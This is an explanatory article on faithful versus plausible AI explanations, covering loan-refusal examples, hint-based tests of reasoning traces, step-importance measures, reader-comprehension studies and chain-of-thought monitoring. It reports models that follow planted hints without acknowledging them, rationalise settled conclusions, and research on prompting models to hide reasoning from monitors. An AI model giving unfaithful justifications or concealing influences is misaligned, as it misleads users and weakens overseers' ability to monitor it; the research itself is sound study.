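# Illusory understanding produced by persuasive but unfaithful AI explanations

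## What AI explanations are for and how they can mislead

An AI explanation is anything offered with an AI system's answer to show why the system gave that answer or why the answer is right. It may be a few highlighted words, a paragraph of reasons, or several pages of working from a language model (an AI system that produces text). Explainable AI became a research field because machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data and store them in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. A doctor or loan officer who has to act on such a system's answer cannot check its reasoning step by step, and explanations are meant to help with this. But an explanation can also convince readers, and make them feel that they understand, when it misdescribes how the system reached its answer or supports an answer that is wrong.

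### What people hoped explanations would do

In slides on the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, Gunning (2017) listed the questions that users would want answered, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The hope behind these questions was that people would accept the system's answers when they were right, reject them when they were wrong, and learn enough about the system to predict what it would do next. According to *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), the field assumed that explanations let users build mental models that match what a system can do.

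Persuasion was also on the list of goals, but with a condition. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the same DARPA programme, that it "comes only as a consequence of understanding" how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. The condition matters because an explanation that merely makes people readier to agree will increase their acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Anyone who counts only the right answers will call the explanation a success and miss the increased acceptance of wrong ones, which researchers call overreliance. Users need discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a general readiness to agree does not improve it.

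### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications, and the model rejects an applicant named Ana. The lender could explain the rejection in several ways.

An explanation could name the parts of Ana's application that counted most against her. Such methods give each input a score, often by changing inputs and seeing how the answer changes. For a photograph or a text, the result is a heat map over regions or words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a version that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal letters. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the entries to Ana's values, one group at a time. Each group's contribution is its average effect on the score over every possible order of the switches. For example,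 if there were only two groups, debts and car, and switching the debts raised her risk score by 5 points when done first and by 3 when done after the car, the debts' contribution would be the average, 4 points. The letter names the groups with the largest contributions.

The lender could instead offer a counterfactual, a small change to the application that would have turned the refusal into an approval. For example, Ana would have got the loan with monthly payments $300 lower. A program finds a counterfactual by searching for similar inputs that lead the model to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes counterfactuals to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. In a related method, explanation by example, the lender shows Ana past applications that the model treats as similar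 to hers.

Written rationales give reasons in ordinary sentences. Developers have made them by training a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote. They can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of explanation a self-explanation.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. Some products show users only a summary, which a model writes from the full trace.

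Apart from the trace, all of these are normally post-hoc explanations, produced after the answer to account for it. A trace may not show the reasoning that led to the answer, although it looks as if it does because it comes first. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports traces in which a model argues for a conclusion that was apparently settled in advance. Given a question and its reverse, a model would switch arguments so as to answer No to both. Probes of the internal representations detected part of the bias before the reasoning began, though these results were preliminary.

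### Faithful, plausible and valid

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually led the system to its answer. It is plausible if it convinces its readers, whether or not it is faithful or correct. Researchers usually credit this distinction to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which drew on earlier work. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) had already separated descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user.

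Neither property shows that the answer is right. An explanation shows that only if it is a valid justification, meaning an argument that establishes the answer even if the system reached it another way.

The refusal of Ana's loan application can show how the properties combine. Suppose the lender's written policy is to refuse anyone whose monthly debt payments, including payments on loans they have guaranteed for others, exceed 40 percent of income. A valid justification shows that the applicant exceeds that limit. But the model learned from old decisions and may have picked up other patterns, such as marking down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Ana has never added up her payments and would believe a plain figure. She does not accept that her brother's loan counts as her debt, and a reason about her car would make no sense to her.

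| Reason in the letter | The facts | Faithful | Plausible | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments are 52% of income | True, and the model refused on that ground | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debt payments are 52% of income | True, but the model refused because of her neighbourhood | No | Yes | Yes |
| Debt payments are 52% of income | The real figure is 30%; the model refused on an outdated file | Yes | Yes | No |
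| Debt payments are 52% of income | The real figure is 30%, and the model refused because of her neighbourhood | No | Yes | No |
| Debt payments are 52% once her brother's guaranteed loan counts | True, and the model refused on that ground | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debt payments are 52% once her brother's guaranteed loan counts | True, but the model refused because of her neighbourhood | No | No | Yes |
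| The car is too old | The model did refuse because of the car, which the policy does not mention | Yes | No | No |
| The car is too old | The model refused because of her neighbourhood | No | No | No |

US credit law requires lenders' explanations to be faithful and requires little else of them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule on refusal notices, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In its example, a lender that refused credit because of the age of the applicant's car must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to creditworthiness. Shanklin and colleagues attribute this requirement partly to the law's purpose of deterring discrimination, since a lender free to choose which reasons to state could give an innocuous one after basing its decision on a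 protected characteristic. The Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement remains in force.

Ana would find it hard to detect the case the law is meant to address. If her payments really are 52 percent of her income but the model refused her because of her neighbourhood, every statement in the letter is true and the refusal is correct under the policy. Only a comparison across applicants would expose the problem, for example if someone from the same neighbourhood with hardly any debt was also refused. In the case of the outdated file, by contrast, the letter faithfully describes bad reasoning, so Ana has a chance to find the mistake and contest it.

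In mathematics, the validity of an explanation matters more and its faithfulness less. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computation one of the company's Claude models used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This explanation is unfaithful to the computation, but it is a valid proof: 6 and 9 make 15, which gives a last digit of 5 and a carried 1, and then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. Anyone can check these steps without knowing what happened inside the model. Mathematicians do something similar when they find a theorem by analogy or a lucky guess and then publish a clean deduction. But the schoolbook method doesn't show the reader where the model's own method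 might go wrong on another sum.

The researchers also found that the model's written steps did match its computation when it calculated the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64. When the model was given a cosine too hard for it to calculate and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. Such steps can look like honest working, and if the hint is wrong, they support a wrong answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, so finding no sign of a calculation doesn't prove that none took place.

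### Jacovi and Goldberg's warning

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. Because that belief has legal consequences, they argue, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario". Such an explanation can lead the judge to approve a reason that played no part in the prediction. An absurd explanation would make the judge suspicious, and a faithful one would at least allow people to object if the model had relied on a bad reason.

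Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that neither users' ratings nor better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. Ratings measure plausibility, since anyone able to see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. To show why better decisions are not evidence either, they imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps of content words more convincing, rely on the answers that come with them, and make better decisions, even though every map is false about what the model used. Usefulness and faithfulness therefore need separate tests.

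Herman had already recognized that relying on human approval could distort the whole field. Users trust explanations that fit their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, user evaluations will, past some point, favor explanations that match the mistake over explanations that match the model. Researchers then publish the methods that score well, and others build on them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations are plausible partly because language models are trained to give coherent, helpful responses and tend to agree with the person asking. If they are right, a similar pressure now acts on the systems themselves.

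An explanation can still be useful if it is not perfectly faithful. Every explanation approximates a model and so loses information, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that human experts also explain their judgements after the fact, and that science tests such explanations rather than discarding them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models had to predict how other models would behave, and explanations from the best performers corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. The same paper describes an explanation of a traffic dilemma that no longer matched the model's choice once the pedestrians' genders were swapped, so explanations that help on average can still mislead in a particular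 case.

How much the warning applies depends on what the reader does with the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, whatever produced them. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a proof that someone has checked is safe to act on however the model found it. The sensible reading seems to be that faithfulness matters more the less the reader can check. It hardly matters for 36 plus 59, but it matters a great deal for the judge, who cannot independently establish whether the defendant will reoffend.

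### Illusory understanding

Illusory understanding is a condition of readers, whereas faithfulness and validity are properties of explanations. Readers have it when their rated understanding is high but their tested understanding is low. Rated understanding is how well people say they understand, usually on a questionnaire. Tested understanding is how well they do on tasks that require understanding, such as predicting the system's next answer or finding a planted error. Psychologists have observed a related condition, the illusion of explanatory depth, in people who overestimate how well they understand everyday devices.

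Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and concluded that explanations improved rated understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding. In an experiment by Sieker and colleagues, systems answered questions about pictures given either in full colour or in greyscale. The researchers chose items that the systems got right in colour but wrong in greyscale. All 160 participants saw the pictures in colour and did not know that some had been changed for the systems; half of them saw explanations with the answers. Given one greyscale photograph, a system answered that the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", though the image contained no green. The explanations generally raised participants' opinion of the system's competence, regardless of how well it was doing. If they had helped people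 see the system's limits, participants who read them should have rated its ability to recognise colours lower.

Those models were small by present standards. Earlier still, participants in *HIVE* (2021), an evaluation of visual explanations, found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. The problem persists with fluent language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

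An unfaithful explanation does not always produce an illusion. Someone who follows a model's explanation that it carried the 1 understands why the sum is 95, and is mistaken only if they believe they now know how the model adds. A faithful explanation can also be so technical that readers think they understand it but fail a test of their understanding. A claim that people understand therefore needs to specify whether they understand why an answer is right or how the system produced it, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

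A company that reports that people understand its system's output has to test their understanding and compare their results with those of similar people who saw the answers without explanations, to show what the explanations added. Some of the answers in the test have to be wrong, so that readers have the chance to reject them. If the company claims that people understand how the system works, it also has to show that the explanations are faithful, at least to a stated degree and on the kind of case in question. If it made the output more legible, meaning easier for a person to follow and check correctly, it has to report the legibility tax, which is the accuracy the system lost as a result.

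## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something that should matter, such as the model's weights, the question or a sentence in the reasoning trace, and observing what happens to the answer and the explanation. They use these indirect tests because there is no full, readable record of how a large model reached its answer. Each test checks only one property a faithful explanation would have, so an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

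### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of this kind. Saliency maps are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones. A network with random weights can no longer recognise anything, so its saliency maps should change drastically. With some popular methods, the maps hardly changed. They mostly traced the outlines of objects, which looks convincing because people would look there too.

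A method that fails this test can't be explaining what the network learned, but passing shows only that the method's maps depend on the weights in some way. The test is little use for written explanations because a language model with random weights produces gibberish, so its stated reasons would change even if the original ones were unfaithful.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test a language model's explanation by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added features to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion, to push models towards a particular answer. The answers shifted, but the models' reasoning traces did not mention the added features. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied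 the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a version of Chen's test on twelve reasoning models whose weights are public. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. Suppose it picks B. The experimenter then asks again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now picks D, the experimenter counts the answer as swayed. The faithfulness rate is the share of swayed answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. Four other hints were a statement that the model had chosen D in an earlier conversation, a data tag labelled as the answer key and containing D, a mention that the grading system expected D, and an offer of D as information from unauthorised access to the key. A sixth hint reordered the options so that the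 wrong one always came first, but it swayed few answers and Young left it out of the main rates.

Chen and colleagues had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's models changed 10,276 answers to match the five text hints, and the rates were mostly much higher. The table gives two scores for the same traces, rounded to whole percentages. For the first, a language model judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. For the second, a program accepted any trace containing certain telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged the rest.

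| Model | Judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

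Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are equally large and almost 25 points apart. The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of model. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), attributes the gap between the scores to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the phrase search and panel accepted 97.3 percent of traces and the judge only 53.9 percent. Most of the traces they disagreed on presumably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as independent reasoning. Rates from papers that used different judges are therefore not comparable. Young's hints were also more explicit than Chen's, which may have made models more likely to mention them, so the higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 is not evidence that its traces became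 more faithful.

Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint acknowledged. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found some acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of traces but in only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

### Hints and the models of 2026

In the system cards (published testing reports) for several of its 2025 models, Anthropic stated that hint tests had become uninformative because newer models hardly used the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes this. It reran Chen's test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series, and all still followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models did so less than those Chen tested. The GPT-5.6 models did so more often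 than most and rarely mentioned the hints.

All thirty models also disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Part of the gap arises because models sometimes solve a question on the second try without using the hint. When the experimenters removed questions that a model could sometimes get right unaided, the gap shrank to 19 points but persisted in every model. If that holds up, readers are least likely to learn about an outside influence when it led to the right answer. The trace may still be a valid justification, but it gives a false impression of what the model can work out without help.

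An automated system ran these experiments, and the post's author is about 85 percent confident in the basic conclusions. OpenAI and Google release only summaries of the reasoning traces, as does Anthropic for its latest models, so a hint missing from a summary may have been in the full trace. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models' reasoning, though still good evidence about what users get to read.

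The judges also disagreed about a transcript in which DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the next step for an 87-year-old woman who understood her condition, showed no sign of depression and refused insulin. The prompt contained a line of code that appeared to leak the expected answer, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its trace, the model argued at length for respecting her refusal, returned to the leaked code several times, and still favoured respecting her refusal at the end. It then answered that the hospital should seek a guardian because she had no family and the decision was irreversible. The answer did not mention the code. Claude Opus 4.8, as judge, called this faithful because the model had discussed the code in its trace and switched to the leaked option. Claude 3 Opus called it unfaithful because the model had argued in its trace against relying on the code. A doctor who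 saw only the answer would have found the case for a guardian sensible and had no reason to suspect the leak.

### What a missing hint proves

A model given a hint may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of 198 hard science questions wrong on a first attempt and 16 of those 52 right on a second, without any hint. If the second attempt had included a hint pointing to the right answer, researchers would have wrongly attributed those 16 changes to the hint. This error is less likely with hints that point to a randomly chosen wrong option, like Young's.

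Even when a hint did sway the model, researchers disagree about what it means if the trace omits the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that no step-by-step narrative can report everything in a model's internal computation, so an omission alone doesn't make a trace unfaithful. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that models write sentences that help them reach an answer, and mentioning a hint often doesn't help. On this view, the model may really be reasoning in the trace, with the hint biasing it at several points, rather than inventing a justification for a settled answer.

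This is a fair point about how the trace was produced, but it helps the reader less. The steps in a trace that omits the hint may still have contributed to the answer, but a reader who wants to know why the model chose D rather than B won't learn what made the difference.

A good score shows only that a model discloses the kinds of influence that experimenters thought to plant. The test also leaves out most runs. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 percent of cases, and many of those traces also failed to mention the cue. An unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the cue or considered and rejected it.

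### Measuring which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, test traces without planting anything. They ask how much each step changed the model's chance of ending up with the answer it actually gave. To find out, they cut the trace off just before the step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how many of the new endings reach the original answer. Then they do the same with the step included. If V is the chance without the step and Q the chance with it, the step's importance is

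A = Q − V.

A positive value means the step made the original answer more likely, and a negative value means it made that answer less likely.

The main example is a geometry problem in which the model checked its own work twice. It first wrote that it had perhaps made an error in the problem setup and should check again, and later that the error was perhaps in the coordinates of point A. Both statements look like routine double-checking. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second led the model to find a wrong sign in the point's position and raised that chance from about 52 percent to about 94 percent, an importance of 0.42.

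Random variation can produce sizeable differences between two batches of 50, so in the worst case a single comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. The researchers therefore pooled batches from neighbouring steps wherever the chance stayed level. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95 percent probability that it had moved the chance by more than 10 points. In their main test set, fewer than 2 percent of steps met that standard.

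They then checked whether language models could identify those steps by reading. A judge scored higher the more it ranked the consequential steps above the others. Random ranking would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would score only around 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best judge not trained for the task scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Models that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.18 to 0.32 on traces with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with correct ones. When the stronger trained models flagged only the top 0.5 percent of steps on problems like those in their training, 55 to 60 percent of the flags were right in wrong-answer traces, compared with 8 to 16 percent in correct-answer traces.

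Du and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Models often commit to a wrong answer only in the sentence that states it, so a judge can score well by flagging that sentence. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the step that made a solution work, which can look like dozens of others, as the two self-checks did. The judges were fairly small models, and stronger ones might do better, although larger size brought little improvement among the trained models. The traces came mostly from small models working on mathematics. Still, the result gives people who read a correct solution reason to doubt that they can tell where the model found the answer.

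A step can score zero for importance even when the answer depends on it or a similar step. This happens if, each time the researchers cut a trace off, the model reliably writes the missing step again or finds another way to reach the answer. For the same reason, a high chance of success before the first step doesn't show that the model could have answered without any working, since it may just be good at producing the working it needs.

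The measure can also detect when stated reasons have little effect on a model's answer, which the hint test misses. The researchers gave a small model 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which readers had strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model's agreement with the cue's verdict rose from 37 to 95 percent, while the share of traces containing at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent. In the other traces produced with the cue, not even a sentence mentioning it made a measurable difference. Such a trace would pass the hint test if it acknowledged the cue, even though the other reasons it gave did little to decide the verdict.

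### Whether people can see the connections

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested human readers in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school arithmetic problems. In each trace they chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again with the rest unchanged. They switched off random variation in the model's output so that only the deletion could cause a change. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the old one, they counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

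From these results they built 50 questions. Each one showed a problem and a trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to find the only one of the four whose deletion would change the target, and they could see how the replacement sentence would begin. All 80 participants had English as a first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

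Participants averaged 29 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. A scientific or technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Participants scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 percent, which is below chance, on Qwen3-32B's. Pooling their judgements didn't help much. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and the paper's abstract says 42 percent of these majority choices were correct. The body of the paper gives 40 percent, which is 10 of the 25 questions, while 42 percent doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions.

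One of the paper's sample questions shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model starts planning the calculation instead of listing the facts. An earlier sentence in the trace that gives the length of the sprints is the more obvious choice, but deleting it changes nothing of substance, since the length is also in the problem.

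A reader who picks the obvious sentence has therefore reasonably judged which information the target uses, but is wrong about what the model would do without that sentence. In another question, most participants chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the trace repeats that fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention had no effect. The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict from reading a trace how the model would behave if the trace were different, but weaker evidence that they misread the argument, because deleting a sentence may have no effect when the model can get the same information elsewhere. Levy and colleagues also had no group of readers who did well, so it is unclear how well anyone could score by reading alone.

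### When the model needs its trace

The main reply to these results is that the tests mostly use tasks a model can do without writing anything down. For example, a model can follow a hint that the answer is D without any working. If a task is too hard to do in one go, the model has to work through it in its trace, and the necessary steps should be readable there. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind made this case in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* repeated their work on eleven models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but seldom did so when using the hint required a calculation.

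METR tested whether models' written reasoning, or trace, reveals their use of a clue when they need the trace to work it out. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a large Qwen model mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, and added clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. To find out which clues needed a trace, the researchers gave each model the clues without the problems and had it answer immediately with just a number. If a model almost never managed this but later got the full problem right, it had almost certainly used its trace to work out the clue. In 21,272 such runs, the researchers found only three in which the trace plausibly showed neither the steps nor any mention of a clue.

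That result depends on a relaxed standard of faithfulness. A trace passed if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In METR's illustration, a model multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, as the clue requires, but claims the idea came from a dream. This meets the relaxed standard because the trace shows all the arithmetic. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the traces were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

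The relaxed standard is enough for monitoring, where the aim is to notice when a model is doing something it shouldn't. METR gave another language model the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solution was genuine. This monitor caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. Experts spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make models hide what they were doing, and the monitor still caught them. Its usefulness would depend on how rare the misconduct was. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the monitor would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. The setting was also artificial, since METR had to instruct the models to use the clues. Models might hide more if developers trained them to.

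So the reply justifies using traces to detect complicated behaviour that needs planning or calculation, such as sabotage, but it does not cover simple influences. METR itself warns that when a model takes a protected characteristic into account in reviewing a résumé, the trace may show no sign of it. Ana's loan refusal is the same kind of case, because a model does not need written working to mark her down for her neighbourhood. The reply also does not show that readers can tell which steps mattered. Levy's result might not carry over to harder tasks, because the arithmetic problems were easy enough that the models may not have needed their traces. But Du and colleagues included competition problems, and their judges still missed most of the steps that led to correct answers.

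The assumption that a model's trace contains the reasoning behind its answers has to be checked again for each new model, because a better model may not need to write out steps that an older one did. A company that relies on this assumption can test it by making the model answer the relevant tasks without a trace. If accuracy barely falls, the company has no grounds for the assumption.

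## Testing whether readers understand or only feel they do

Even a faithful explanation fails if its readers misunderstand it, and asking them whether they understand is a poor way to find out. To see whether readers understand as well as they think they do, researchers have to ask them to rate their understanding and then test the same people. Of the 97 user studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, 22 measured rated understanding and 25 measured tested understanding, but only nine measured both.

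### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people think they understand everyday devices better than they do, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

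The size of the illusion depends on the kind of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their understanding of devices and of natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows. People overrated themselves much less, if at all, on film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, and facts such as the capitals of countries, and Keil (2003) describes those ratings as well calibrated. Knowing how an AI system reaches its answers is knowledge of causes, so it is the kind that people overrate most.

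*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four suspected causes of illusory understanding. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they see. They mistake knowing the names of a machine's parts for knowing how the parts work. They can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, whereas they know when they have named a country's capital correctly. And most people rarely practise explaining complicated things. Someone who has just read which facts a loan model uses can name those facts, and may easily conclude that they know how the model works.

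However, a fall in ratings is weak evidence on its own. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after people tried to explain how a zip works, they said they knew less about how snow forms, although they had learned nothing about snow in the meantime. At least part of the fall must be a general loss of confidence, so the size of the fall doesn't show how badly someone had misjudged a particular topic. To measure that, researchers need a task with right and wrong answers.

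The wording of the rating question matters too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio waves carry the sound. When asked whether they understand how a device works, people may likewise answer the easier question of whether they can use it. Someone who knows what to type into a chatbot could honestly say they understand how it works.

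### Applying the method to a loan model

Chromik and colleagues asked participants to imagine they were private lenders on a website where people request loans. A model made up of 100 decision trees that voted on the outcome used seven facts about the borrower and the loan to predict the risk of a missed payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with facts that raised the predicted risk shaded red and facts that lowered it shaded blue. Software calculated each fact's contribution by a method like the one described earlier for Ana's refusal letter. For one request, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 percent. Participants could also load other requests and invent their own to see what the model would predict.

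Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 online workers did so alone. The online workers first spent five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the shaded table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, answered eight test questions and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant knowing which facts the model had and what it predicted, 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the facts, and 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and how values might interact.

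| Average rating after | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions alone | Not measured | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group averaged 2.66, both about one more than the 1.86 expected from random guessing.

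Writing an account of the model significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with fewer than 7 online. Taking the test didn't significantly change the online group's ratings, and the moderated group's ratings rose slightly. People evidently couldn't tell how badly they were doing until they saw the results. Then 72 of the 107 online workers lowered their ratings, and the online group's average ended up below its level before anyone saw an explanation.

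This is good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but it doesn't show that the explanations taught them nothing. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so there is no baseline score. The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 also came after extra time with the same model, so practice may explain some of it. The rating scale doesn't exactly match the test either. A participant could truthfully claim level 4, knowing which facts mattered most, and still be unable to say whether a borrower's predicted risk was above or below 40 percent.

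The shading was also better suited to explaining single predictions than to teaching people how the model behaves in general. The contributions in each row added up to the model's prediction, but the same fact can have different effects in different rows. For example, being self-employed might add a lot of risk for someone with a poor credit record and almost none for anyone else. A reader who learns one typical effect for each fact and adds them up will get new cases wrong, even though every explanation they read was accurate for its own case.

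### Predicting what the system will do

Six of the eight test questions used forward simulation, in which participants see a new case and predict the system's answer. They chose one of five ranges for the borrower's risk. In the other two questions, they picked which of three requests had the highest or lowest predicted risk.

In counterfactual simulation, the experimenter takes a case for which the participant already knows the system's answer, changes something in it, and asks what the system would answer now. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked such questions about a chart showing how a model's prediction for one person varied with their blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). One question was whether raising the person's glucose to 135 would change the prediction from low risk to high risk. About 85 percent of answers to the questions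 on this chart were right. But the chart contained the answers, so these questions tested whether people could read the chart. To test whether readers have learned how the system behaves, the experimenter has to ask about changes that the explanation doesn't cover.

Suppose Ana's loan refusal letter correctly states that her debt payments are 52 percent of her income, but the model refused her because of her neighbourhood. A reader who believes the letter will wrongly answer yes when asked whether the model would still refuse her at a different address. That answer reveals a false belief about the model, but it doesn't show whether the explanation or the reader was at fault, which is one reason to test faithfulness separately.

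High scores can also mislead. If a lender's model approves 80 percent of applicants, someone who always predicts approval will score 80 percent without understanding the model. A person who knows the subject can also score well on an accurate system by working out the right answer and assuming the system will give it. The test therefore needs a balanced mix of answers and some cases that the system gets wrong. Participants shouldn't see the explanation for a test case before they answer, because it may reveal the answer. Even people who can predict a system's answers may not reject the wrong ones when they use it.

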